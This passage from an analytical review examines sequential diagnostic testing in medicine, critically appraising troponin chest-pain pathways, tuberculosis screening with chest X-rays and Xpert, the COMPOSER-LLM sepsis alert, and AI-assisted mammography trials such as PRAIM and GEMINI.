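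Shared errors affect sensitivity much less. Of 100 ill patients, the first test misses 5 and the second misses 10. If the clinic requires two positives, the pathway finds 85 of the 100 when the tests miss different patients, and 90 when the second test misses all 5 that the first missed. Shared misses help under this rule because the second test loses fewer of the patients the first one found. If the clinic acts on either positive, however, and the second test misses the same 5 patients as the first, sensitivity stays at 95% instead of rising to 99.5%.

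To predict how a second test will perform, an auditor therefore needs its specificity among the first test's false alarms, not just the supplier's figure for ordinary patients. In the worst case above, the second test clears only 180 of those 270 false alarms, or 67%, even though its overall specificity is 90%.

### Rule out, rule in or observe

Hospitals look for heart attacks by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. *Acute coronary syndrome rule out strategies in the emergency department* (2025) reports that only about 15% of patients with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or unstable angina.

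A second troponin sample taken straight after the first would repeat its errors. A patient who arrives soon after the pain begins may not have released much troponin yet, and one with long-standing heart damage will have a high level every time. Troponin pathways reduce these errors by delaying the second sample and measuring how much the level has changed.

The Australian RAPID-TnT trial tested a pathway with samples an hour apart. Lambrakis, Papendick and colleagues (2021), in *Late Outcomes of the RAPID-TnT Randomized Controlled Trial*, give its rules, with troponin in nanograms per litre:

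| Decision | Troponin results |
|---|---|
| Rule out and discharge | Below 5 if symptoms began more than 3 hours earlier, or no more than 12 with a change of less than 3 |
| Observe and test again | 13–51 with a change of less than 5, or no more than 12 with a change of 3–4 |
| Rule in and admit | At least 52, or a change of 5 or more |

In this trial, about 14% of patients had raised troponin in a pattern that suggested chronic injury, compared with 4% who had the usual kind of heart attack, in which a plaque in an artery ruptures. A rule based only on whether troponin was high twice would have given many false alarms.

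*Diagnostic validation of a novel high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay* gives a rough idea of each group's size. Among 1,415 patients, 12.1% of whom had a heart attack, a similar pathway with a newer assay ruled out 54.3% and ruled in 16.5%. Its sensitivity was 97.7%, and 99.5% of the patients it ruled out were not having a heart attack. Only 58.5% of those it ruled in were having one, so ruling in is closer to a decision to investigate than to a diagnosis.

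The remaining 29% went into the observation group. The published figures imply that about 7% of this group had a heart attack, which is below the average for all patients but far too high to send everyone home. Nearly a fifth of all the heart attacks were in this group, so the pathway's safety depends heavily on what the hospital does next for these patients.

### Trials of faster pathways

*High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin on Presentation to Rule Out Myocardial Infarction* (Anand, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest trial, HiSTORIC, which covered 31,492 patients at seven Scottish hospitals. The hospitals switched to a faster pathway in a stepped-wedge design. Under the old rules, doctors had to wait until at least six hours after symptoms began to rule out a heart attack.

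The new pathway ruled out a heart attack in patients whose first troponin level was below 5, unless they had arrived within two hours of their first symptoms. These early arrivals, and anyone with a level of 5 or more, had another test three hours after arriving. The pathway then ruled out a heart attack if their level had changed by less than 3 and was still below the diagnostic limit (16 for women and 34 for men). The trial enrolled only patients whose first result was below that limit.

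| Outcome | Old pathway | New pathway | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of stay | 10.1 hours | 6.8 hours | 22% shorter (17% to 27%) |
| Discharged from the emergency department | 50% | 71% | Odds ratio 1.59 (1.45 to 1.75) |
| Heart attack or cardiac death after discharge, 30 days | 57 (0.4%) | 56 (0.3%) | Odds ratio 1.97 (0.95 to 4.08) |
| Heart attack or cardiac death after discharge, 1 year | 396 (2.7%) | 307 (1.8%) | Odds ratio 1.02 (0.74 to 1.40) |
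| Death from any cause, 1 year | 852 (5.8%) | 868 (5.2%) | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12) |

The 30-day result is confusing because the raw rate fell slightly but the adjusted odds nearly doubled. The trial also did not show that the new pathway was no more than half a percentage point worse. The adjustment is meant to separate the effect of the pathway from changes over time, which is difficult when every hospital switches within six months and only 113 patients have the outcome.

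When Anand and colleagues instead compared the same calendar months before and after the switch, the odds of a heart attack or cardiac death within 30 days were about half as high with the new pathway (odds ratio 0.48, interval 0.29 to 0.80). This comparison has the opposite weakness, because any other improvement in care between the two periods would make the pathway look more effective than it was.

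They conclude that the pathway is "both safe and effective". The evidence for a shorter stay is strong, but "safe" overstates the results of a trial that missed its main safety target. The one-year results are still fairly reassuring, and deaths from any cause did not rise.

RAPID-TnT randomised individual patients, which avoids the problem of trends over time. It compared the one-hour pathway with standard care, in which the second sample came after three hours and doctors saw every troponin result of 29 or less as "29 or less". The one-hour pathway discharged more patients directly from the emergency department (45.0% against 32.3%), and those patients left after a median of 3.8 hours instead of 4.2. At 30 days, the rate of death or heart attack met the trial's standard for being no worse.

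Lambrakis and colleagues report less reassuring results at one year. Among all 3,270 patients they followed, 5.0% in the one-hour group died or had a heart attack, compared with 3.8% under standard care (hazard ratio 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.95 to 1.83). Among the 2,993 whose first troponin was 29 or less, the rates were 3.7% and 2.3%, a statistically significant difference.

The pathway may have caused some of this harm by changing what doctors did after discharge or admission. Patients whose doctors could see their exact low results had more coronary angiograms (invasive X-rays of the heart's arteries) and fewer functional tests, such as stress tests. Lambrakis and colleagues suggest that ruling out a heart attack may have made doctors too confident that the patient had no heart disease.

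But the finding could also be due to chance. It comes from a subgroup analysis that was preplanned but exploratory. There were 25 deaths in the one-hour group and 12 under standard care, and 8 of the 13 extra deaths were not cardiovascular. A different troponin pathway seems unlikely to have caused those 8.

### The observation group

In RAPID-TnT, no patient whose highest troponin result was below 5 died within a year. The excess deaths and heart attacks appeared to occur mainly among patients whom the one-hour pathway had ruled in or placed under observation.

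That does not show that observation harmed them. The pathway put these patients in those groups because their results were worse, so they would have had more deaths and heart attacks anyway. Lambrakis and colleagues found no significant difference in outcomes between the two arms among patients whose highest troponin was between 5 and 51. One clinician nevertheless told the limbic, a medical news site, that he had reservations about how the pathway manages its intermediate group.

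The HiSTORIC results are more favourable. *Safety of Using Risk Stratification Along With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2025) divides patients into a low-risk group, with a first troponin below 5, and an intermediate group, with a first troponin between 5 and the diagnostic limit.

| | Low: old | Low: new | Intermediate: old | Intermediate: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of stay | 6.9 hours | 4.7 hours | 15.8 hours | 11.0 hours |
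| Discharged from the emergency department | 62% | 83% | 36% | 55% |
| Heart attack or cardiac death within a year, among those discharged | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

The intermediate group saved more time than the low-risk group, 4.8 hours compared with 2.2. Most patients in the intermediate group needed a second sample under either pathway, but they could have it sooner under the new one.

The last row leaves out everyone the hospital admitted. The new pathway changed which patients went home, so the two columns for each group cover different kinds of patients. The fall from 3.4% to 2.4% suggests that doctors got better at choosing whom to discharge, but it does not show that any patient's risk went down. Even under the new pathway, about one in 42 intermediate patients who went home had a heart attack or died of heart disease within a year, which is a good reason to arrange follow-up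 for them.

Faster testing does little for patients above the diagnostic limit. *Implementation of an early rule-out pathway for myocardial infarction*, a before-and-after study, found that the median stay fell from about 7 hours to 5 for patients with a first troponin between 5 and 14. For patients above 14, the limit for that assay, the median was about 38 hours before and 43 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

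Algorithms might help with patients who have raised troponin, since doctors must work out whether they have had a heart attack or have another kind of heart damage. The RAPIDx AI trial tested decision support for these patients at 12 Australian hospitals, which were randomly assigned to use it or not. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2024), the decision support did not reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or unplanned readmissions within six months, but it got more patients onto recommended drugs and improved the choice of patients for angiography. The summary in the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) adds that adverse events did not increase.

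### Time saved in ordinary practice

Hospitals outside trials may not see the shorter stays. *Acute coronary syndrome rule out strategies in the emergency department* found that rapid pathways were widespread in British emergency departments but had little effect on length of stay. It suggests that general pressure on the departments probably explains this. If a pathway clears a patient after one hour but no doctor is free to discharge them until the fifth, their stay is no shorter.

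Laboratories can also be a bottleneck. *Cardiac troponin at the point of care*, a review, estimates that a single sample can identify 20–50% of patients as low risk, but says that transporting and processing samples takes up much of the time this could save. Testing at the bedside would avoid some of the delay.

In LoDED, a trial with 632 patients, a single-sample pathway did not increase the share who left hospital within four hours. Anand and colleagues suggest as one explanation that doctors may already have been discharging the easiest patients quickly. The trial may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

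### Chest X-rays followed by a molecular test

Tuberculosis programmes often use two tests in series. Software or a doctor checks a chest X-ray for signs of the disease, and people whose X-ray is suspicious give a sputum sample for Xpert, a test that detects the bacterium's DNA.

*Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* describes this sequence in district health facilities in Vietnam. Software and physicians both interpreted every X-ray over nine months in 2022. Adding up the three quarters gives:

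| | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Had a chest X-ray | 24,945 |
| Flagged by the software | 3,650 |
| Flagged by a physician | 2,281 |
| Had a valid Xpert result | 2,061 |
| Tested positive on Xpert | 397 |

Of the 397 people who tested positive, 387 had X-rays that both the software and a physician had flagged. People flagged by both accounted for 1,337 of the Xpert tests. The other 724 tests found 10 cases, so requiring both to flag an X-ray before testing would have cut testing by about a third and missed 2.5% of the cases found. This is a large saving if Xpert cartridges are scarce, but nobody knows how many cases were among the people who had no Xpert test.

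Even if every Xpert test had gone to someone the software flagged, 1,589 of the 3,650 people flagged (44%) would have had no valid second test result. Completing the second test matters as much as the accuracy of the tests, because a patient who never has it goes untreated just as if it had been negative. The pathway's sensitivity is therefore Se1 × the share of flagged patients tested × Se2. If only 56% of flagged patients had the second test, the 85.5% in the worked example would fall to 48%.

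The second test may also have low sensitivity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, mentioned earlier, followed 483 people in South Africa who lived with someone with drug-resistant tuberculosis. A single routine sputum sample found 7 of the 23 existing cases, a sensitivity of about 30%. If software flagged 90% of people with tuberculosis and clinicians then treated only those with a positive sample, about 27% of people with the disease would be treated.

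Taking two or three more samples found the other 16 cases. A further 38 people developed tuberculosis during a median follow-up of 4.6 years. A conservative default for this group would therefore be to take more sputum from anyone with a suspicious X-ray and a negative first sample, and to keep following them up. These figures cover diagnoses and don't measure patient outcomes.

### How COMPOSER-LLM decides

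COMPOSER-LLM, the later version of the sepsis model, applies a second test only in the middle zone. Shashikumar and colleagues chose a zone from 0.5 to 0.75 because alerts for scores in that range were often false. The system works as follows:

1. Starting two hours after triage, COMPOSER calculates a sepsis risk score every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert without any further check.
2. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the software divides all of the patient's notes since admission into short, overlapping passages. It then searches them for about 50 signs, such as fever, low blood pressure or a suspected bacterial infection, retrieving the five most relevant passages for each.
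3. A language model reads those passages and answers yes or no to whether the sign is present, with a brief reason. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
4. A calculator uses the answers to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure, pancreatitis and a blood clot in the lung.
5. An alert fires if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model found a suspected bacterial infection.

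The ranking uses Bayes' rule. For each disease, the calculator multiplies how common it is by how often patients with it have each of the signs found:

P(disease | signs) ∝ P(disease) × P(sign 1 | disease) × P(sign 2 | disease) × …

Like the formula for tests in series, the calculator assumes that the signs are independent given the disease. They are not, since a patient with a fever is also likely to have raised inflammatory markers. The calculator counts the two as separate evidence, so its probabilities are probably too extreme. That may not matter much, because the system uses only the ranking of the diseases.

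The language model extracts facts, and the calculator makes the diagnosis. This division of labour seems important. When Shashikumar and colleagues instead asked the language model directly whether patients in the middle zone had sepsis, the system had a sensitivity of 34.4% and a precision of 35.1%. Scores above 0.75 still triggered alerts in that version, so those alerts can have caught at most 34.4% of patients with sepsis. At least half of the patients with sepsis whom the full system found must therefore have come from the middle zone.

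### The effect on alerts

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the system on visits to two emergency departments. The stored data covered 1,746 visits between September and December 2023, 16.6% of them by patients with sepsis. They tuned the system on the September visits and tested it on the rest. They then ran it on 754 new visits in May and June 2024, 18.4% of which involved sepsis.

| | COMPOSER alone, cut-off 0.6 | COMPOSER-LLM |
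|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, stored data | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Precision, stored data | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| Sensitivity, new visits | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Precision, new visits | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms in a 20-bed unit, new visits | One every 1.5 hours | One every 5.8 hours |

By these percentages, both versions found about 98 of the 139 patients with sepsis in the new visits, while the number of patients with a false alarm fell from roughly 290 to 70. The similar results on new visits are also a good sign because many of the notes would have been incomplete when the system read them.

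A second test that could only cancel alerts would have lowered sensitivity. COMPOSER-LLM avoids most of that loss because it also adds alerts for some patients who score below the old cut-off. As with CoDoC, the two versions may have missed different patients even if their totals are equal. An auditor should ask how many patients with sepsis lost an alert and how many gained one, and check whether those who lost one were sicker.

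### Problems with the precision figures

The improvement in precision may be smaller than it looks because the study counts correct and false alerts differently. The system is supposed to alert nurses whenever severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and an infection is suspected. If the paper describes the counting accurately, an alert for a patient with sepsis counts as correct if severe sepsis is anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counts as false only if severe sepsis ranks first. An alert for a patient without sepsis would therefore not count against the system if severe sepsis ranked second.

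How much this matters depends on how many such alerts there were. With another 100 among the new visits, precision would be about 36% instead of 58.2%. That would still be higher than the 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, but by much less.

The same problem affects a comparison between two versions of COMPOSER-LLM. The version that used only signs of sepsis, without ranking other diagnoses, had the same sensitivity on stored data but a precision of 31.9%. Ranking the alternatives appears to add 21 percentage points of precision, but some of that difference could come from the counting rule, which favors the version with the ranking. Recounting every alert that would have fired would show whether it does.

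The sensitivity figures leave out patients with sepsis whose scores never rose above 0.5, because the study excluded them. If 10% of patients with sepsis were in this group, a measured sensitivity of 72% would mean that the system found about 65% of all patients with sepsis. The exclusion doesn't affect precision, since patients who stay below 0.5 never trigger an alert. Shashikumar and colleagues compare the system's sensitivity with that of other sepsis models tested on all patients, but the exclusion makes this comparison unfair.

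Much of the improvement also comes from knowing that a doctor suspects an infection. In a separate analysis of patients for whom doctors had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, the old model had a precision of 55.4%, about the same as COMPOSER-LLM achieved across all patients. COMPOSER-LLM reached 80.1% in this group. But the study's definition of sepsis requires blood cultures and antibiotics, so patients with those orders had already met part of it, which was bound to raise precision.

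### The 50 false positives

The study's main evidence that the remaining false alarms are useful is the review described earlier, in which two doctors found a suspected bacterial infection in 31 or 32 of 50 false positives. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that most of these patients would benefit from the alert. If those alerts counted as useful, about 84% of alerts among the new visits would be correct or useful.

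This interpretation is too generous. The doctors judged whether an infection was suspected when the alert fired, not whether the patient turned out to have one, although the abstract says that 62% "had bacterial infections". The system also requires a suspected infection before it sends any alert from the middle zone, so finding one in the record mainly confirms that the language model processed the notes correctly. The doctors could not find one in 18 or 19 of the 50 patients. Some of those patients may have scored above 0.75, where the system does not check the notes. For the others, the language model must have flagged a suspected infection that two doctors did not find.

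The review also does not show that an alert would have changed anything. If a suspected infection is already in the notes, a doctor has probably thought of it, and an alert may only give the nurse information the team already has. It would be more useful to count the patients whose treatment had not started when the alert fired and measure how long they then waited for antibiotics.

### Effects on patients

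The original COMPOSER's launch coincided with a fall in sepsis deaths, but that does not show that deaths would also fall with COMPOSER-LLM, which would send nurses different alerts about different patients. The new system ran silently, so it could not have changed anyone's treatment. Shashikumar and colleagues call for prospective studies of its effect on care and outcomes.

Such a study would need to measure delay as well as accuracy. A patient in the middle zone can't trigger an alert until a doctor has begun a note or a scan report is available. Half of the patients with sepsis in each part of the study developed it within about two to three hours of triage, so waiting even an hour for a note could use up much of the warning time. Fewer false alarms might make nurses respond faster to the alerts they get, which could make up for the wait. A trial could test this by randomly assigning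 patients with scores between 0.6 and 0.75 to an immediate alert or to the check of their notes.

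## A second algorithm that questions a normal mammogram reading

The later version of COMPOSER can cancel a sepsis alert as well as add one, but several breast-screening programmes have tried software that can only prompt an upward override. As in GEMINI, the software prompts radiologists to look again at a mammogram they have read as normal, and they decide whether to recall the woman.

### Double reading and arbitration

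Double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently, is standard in much of Europe. Programmes differ in how they resolve disagreements. In the Scottish service in the GEMINI study, a third reader decides. In Germany, the two readers and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference whenever at least one reader finds something suspicious.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that, at 12 German screening sites, about 118 cases went to a conference for every 1,000 women screened. The radiologists recalled 42 of these women and diagnosed breast cancer in 6. Conferences therefore mostly override downward, clearing nearly two-thirds of the women whose mammograms at least one reader had found suspicious.

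Programmes use a second reader because individual radiologists miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) compared ten German radiologists with software on mammograms from 15,356 women. Of the 115 cancers found by either the readers or the software, one radiologist found 88 on average, and two together found 105. Two readers whose mistakes were independent would have found about 109, so radiologists seem to miss some of the same cancers. A prompt from the software can help readers find these cancers if the software does not miss them too. It can also help when one reader was suspicious but arbitration cleared the woman.

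This kind of override has a fairly safe default. If the software breaks down or misses a cancer, the woman still gets ordinary double reading. That protection would be weaker if readers became less careful because they expected the software to catch their mistakes.

### The alert in PRAIM

The German study, called PRAIM, ran from July 2021 to February 2023 in the national programme for women aged 50 to 69. Eisemann and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women, whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

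The software is a mammogram viewer that uses two kinds of model. One tags about 60% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. The other picks out the most suspicious 1.5% and can trigger an alert, which the study calls a safety net. Other examinations get no label. The alert works as follows:

1. The radiologist reads the examination without seeing whether the second model finds it suspicious.
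2. If the radiologist marks it as normal but the model's score is above the threshold, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked.
3. The radiologist either keeps the normal reading or changes it to suspicious.
4. If the reading changes, the case goes to a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

Because radiologists commit to a reading before they see an alert, they are less likely to follow the software without thinking.

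An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through the AI viewer. This group had 260,739 women, and the control group had 201,079. These are the results of the alert in the AI group:

| Step | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% of the AI group |
| Reader marked it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
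| Reader accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Breast cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

About one in eleven of the examinations with a visible alert led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a high yield for screening. Readers rejected the alert for the other 1,156 examinations. Some of the women in those examinations may also have had cancer, and only follow-up can show how many.

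### Why 204 is not the number of extra cancers

Eisemann and colleagues' data do not show that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise", as their paper claims. For 152,970 women, or 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer. When that reader marked a cancer as normal and then accepted the alert, the other reader may already have marked the same mammogram as suspicious, which would have sent the case to a consensus conference without the alert. This could also happen when both readers used the viewer, since each read independently.

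We can roughly guess how often the other reader would have caught the cancer from the results of Lehnen and colleagues. In their study, an average reader missed 23 of the cancers that the software flagged, and the other reader caught 13 of them. If the same proportion held in PRAIM, about 115 of the 204 cancers would have reached a conference anyway, and both readers would have missed the other 90 or so.

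The true number could be even lower. The alert in PRAIM covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, while the software in the other study flagged 8%. Cancers in the top 1.5% are probably easier to see, so a second reader would catch more of them. To count the extra cancers properly, an auditor would need to know what the other reader had decided before the alert appeared.

### Correcting for the radiologists' choices

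Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the normal tag in its worklist before choosing. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not zoom in on all four images at once for part of the study, and because marks made in different viewers did not display well together at consensus conferences.

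The AI group therefore received more of the easy examinations. The software had tagged 59.4% of that group's examinations as normal, compared with 53.3% of the control group's. The researchers had not expected this imbalance and had to change their planned analysis.

They used overlap weighting. They first estimated the probability, e, that each examination would be read with AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether the software tagged it as normal. Each examination in the AI group then got a weight of 1 − e, and each one in the control group got a weight of e.

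If a pair of radiologists uses the AI viewer for 95 of 100 similar examinations, each of those 95 gets a weight of 0.05 and each of the other 5 gets a weight of 0.95, so both groups have a total weight of 4.75. A pair that uses the viewer for half of 100 examinations adds 25 to each group. The method balances the two groups and gives the most influence to radiologists who regularly read both with and without the viewer.

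| | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and 2.5% fewer recalls (interval from 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more). In the raw figures, it had about 8% more cancers detected and 16% more recalls. Some adjustment was necessary, but the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends entirely on the adjustment.

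Correcting for the easier examinations should have raised the AI group's recall rate, but the rate fell from 44.5 to 37.4. The fall must therefore come mainly from adjusting for the readers. Radiologists who used the AI viewer most may simply have recalled more women than their colleagues did.

Eisemann and colleagues tested the method with a placebo analysis, in which there was no real effect to find, and got a difference of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to include a bias more than half as large as the main result. The adjustment also treated all examinations without a normal tag alike. Among these, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group. Differences between screening sites might explain this, but the AI group could also have had slightly more cancers to find.

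The size of the effect also calls for caution because the alerts seem to explain only part of it. One extra cancer per 1,000 women would mean about 260 in a group as large as the AI group, which is more than the 204 cancers found after alerts, even if all 204 were extra. If only 90 were extra, the alerts would explain about a third of the gain. This comparison is rough because the weighting gives some women more influence than others. The rest of the gain could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000. Readers may also have looked harder at examinations without a normal tag, or the adjustment may have left some bias.

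### Examinations tagged normal

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds for unlabelled ones. Examinations in the alert group took 99 seconds. But the study could measure reading time only in the AI viewer, so it does not show how much time the tag saved. Radiologists would probably read an obviously normal mammogram quickly even without the tag.

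Readers still sent 8,032 tagged examinations in the AI group to a conference. They recalled 1,905 of the women examined and found 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 tagged examinations overall.

The tag may have made some readers less careful. In the control group, readers found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. At that rate, readers in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal, but they found 20. The difference is close to the limit of what chance would produce, and the counts are not adjusted for differences between readers. The possibility is still worth checking, because the software's alert could prevent some missed cancers while its tag causes others.

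Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a workflow in which nobody reads the tagged examinations. This would have cut reading by 56.7%. The AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the control group, with a 15% lower recall rate.

Every woman in PRAIM had a human reader. The simulation counts a cancer as lost only if a reader had found it despite the normal tag, so any cancers that readers missed because of the tag do not count against automation. Like the CoDoC tests, the simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before, even though a much larger share of them would be suspicious.

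### Extra reviews in GEMINI

In GEMINI, the software had no role until routine reading was over, which makes the extra cancers it helped find much easier to count. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covers 10,889 women screened around Aberdeen in 2023. Routine double reading and arbitration found 106 cancers. The software, called Mia, then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had decided not to recall. Senior readers reviewed these cases and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer.

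This works out at 122 reviews and 5 recalls for each extra cancer. Most reviews (63%) took less than 30 seconds. Based on the recorded times, the panel spent between half an hour and 1.7 hours per extra cancer. Two or three people took part in each review, so each extra cancer took about 245 to 365 individual readings. That is roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times the 205 or so readings that routine double reading took for each cancer it found, not counting arbitration.

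Radiologists had already debated four of the 11 cancers in arbitration and decided against recall, and the prompt led the panel to reverse that decision. The panel also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious ones. Some of the 11 cancers may therefore have been found because senior readers took a fresh look with a lower threshold for recall, not just because of the software's choice of cases. A hospital could test this by including some unflagged examinations without telling the panel which they were.

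The panel decided not to recall 1,290 women. In just over half of these cases, the suspicious area had not changed notably since earlier mammograms. The software did not use earlier mammograms, so the readers had good reason to overrule it. In another 30%, the area looked benign.

A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 women, led to 45 recalls and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The looser threshold needed 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls to find one more cancer, compared with its average of 122 reviews per cancer.

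### Women whose images the software did not read

Because of an IT fault, the software never received images from 4,992 of the 17,421 women who attended screening. It also excluded 1,260 of the remaining examinations, about one in ten, because they fell outside its intended use. All of these women still had routine double reading, but if the software had been as useful for them as for the other women, it would have led to about six more cancer diagnoses.

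The published gain is 1 extra cancer detected per 1,000 women whose mammograms the software read. Among all women who attended, the gain was about 0.6 per 1,000. Most of the difference comes from the IT fault, which the hospital can fix, but the exclusions would continue unless the software changes.

### Live results and simulations

GEMINI evaluated 17 workflows, and only the extra review just described ran live. For the others, the study used the software's stored results to estimate what would have happened. In the main workflow, the software also replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader that a woman does not need recall.

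| Workflow | Type | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Software replaces some second readings | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both together | Live and simulated | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The published saving of "up to 31%" assumes that one person does each extra review. In the live study, two or three people took part in each one, and with that many the combined workflow would save 25% or 19%. By the same arithmetic, the extra review alone added about 12% to 18% to the number of readings, not the 6% that one reviewer would add.

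The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the same way, although a first reader with no colleague reading after them might take more care or might rely on the software. Simulations are common in this field, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* classes 11 of its 13 studies as simulations on stored data.

### Software as a third reader

Another option is to use the software as a third reader that can send a case to a consensus conference on its own. Lehnen and colleagues tested this at one German screening unit. The readers could see the software's result at the conference but not during their own reading. Of the 115 cancers detected, 10 were flagged only by the software, which raised the number detected by 9.5% compared with double reading.

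The larger ScreenTrustCAD study used a similar design with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report that two radiologists plus software found 269 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists alone.

| | GEMINI | Lehnen and colleagues | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
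| Extra reviews or consensus discussions | 1,345 | 861 | 1,898 |
| Extra recalls | 55 | 149 | 87 |
| Extra cancers | 11 | 10 | 19 |
| Reviews per extra cancer | 122 | 86 | 100 |
| Recalls per extra cancer | 5 | 15 | 5 |

All three studies needed a similar number of reviews to find each extra cancer, but the German unit recalled three times as many women per extra cancer. Its conference recalled 17% of the cases that only the software had flagged, while the Scottish and Swedish readers recalled 4% to 5%. So the effect of the same kind of prompt depends heavily on how readily people agree with it.

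Readers can also be too reluctant to agree with the software. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious made the Stockholm radiologists more likely to dismiss the cases it flagged. If so, the software may have flagged other cancers that the radiologists dismissed.

In the German study, the software missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found. Four were triple-negative, a type that tends to grow quickly. The misses did no harm because the software worked alongside the two readers and could not cancel their suspicions.

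### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or harm during the woman's lifetime. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* points out that people often confuse it with a false positive. A woman with a false positive learns after more tests that she does not have cancer. An overdiagnosed woman has cancer, is likely to be treated for it, and never finds out that she didn't need the treatment.

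Estimates of overdiagnosis vary from none to more than half of the cancers found by screening. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from European breast-imaging specialists, cites a more recent estimate of about 15%. *Mammographic screening*, a review, gives a similar figure of one in seven for women screened every two years from age 50 to 74, and reports 11% to 22% in randomised trials.

The overdiagnosis rate could be higher among the extra cancers that software finds. *ESR Essentials* explains that slow-growing cancers are more likely to be overdiagnosed and tend to be easier to see on a mammogram, because they more often contain specks of calcium or have spiky edges. If software is trained to find these signs, the extra cancers it finds may be mostly slow-growing.

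PRAIM offers some support for this worry. Of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, about 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some DCIS becomes invasive. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Readers in the AI group also found more grade 1 invasive cancers, the least aggressive grade, and fewer grade 3 cancers. It is hard to see how an alert could reduce the number of grade 3 cancers found, so that decrease may reflect chance or leftover differences between the groups.

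Lehnen and colleagues found that nine of the ten cancers that only the software flagged were invasive, but all nine were of a relatively slow-growing type. They raise the possibility of overdiagnosis.

Other evidence, though based on small numbers, suggests that many of the extra cancers matter. None of the 11 in GEMINI was low-grade. Seven were invasive, and three of the four cases of DCIS were high-grade. In ScreenTrustCAD, 5 of the 19 extra cancers were invasive and either larger than two centimetres or already in the lymph nodes.

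A slow-growing cancer can also become dangerous if nobody treats it. Eisemann and colleagues point out that some of the extra DCIS might otherwise have turned up later as invasive cancer. The harm from overdiagnosis also depends on the treatment. *ESR Essentials* suggests that doctors could monitor some women with low-risk disease instead of operating.

Later diagnoses should make it clearer whether the extra cancers were worth finding. Suppose software adds one cancer per 1,000 women at screening. If all of these cancers would eventually have caused symptoms, diagnoses in later years should fall by about one per 1,000. If they fall by only 0.4, the other 0.6 were overdiagnosed. The count has to include cancers found at later screening rounds, because a slow-growing cancer may not cause symptoms before the next round.

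The MASAI results given earlier show why counting interval cancers alone is not enough. The number of extra cancers found at screening far exceeded the drop in interval cancers. Taken at face value, this means most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never.

### Follow-up for interval cancers

The PRAIM and GEMINI papers do not include interval cancers, because not enough time had passed. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women in PRAIM for two to three years, including those whose readers rejected an alert. The GEMINI team planned to use the screening centre's standard audit of interval cancers, and Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up.

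Follow-up of rejected prompts should show how often readers were wrong to dismiss them, though in some cases readers are right. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, a Norwegian study, examines mammograms that software scored in the top 5% but two radiologists read as normal. It selected women who stayed free of cancer through two more screening rounds.

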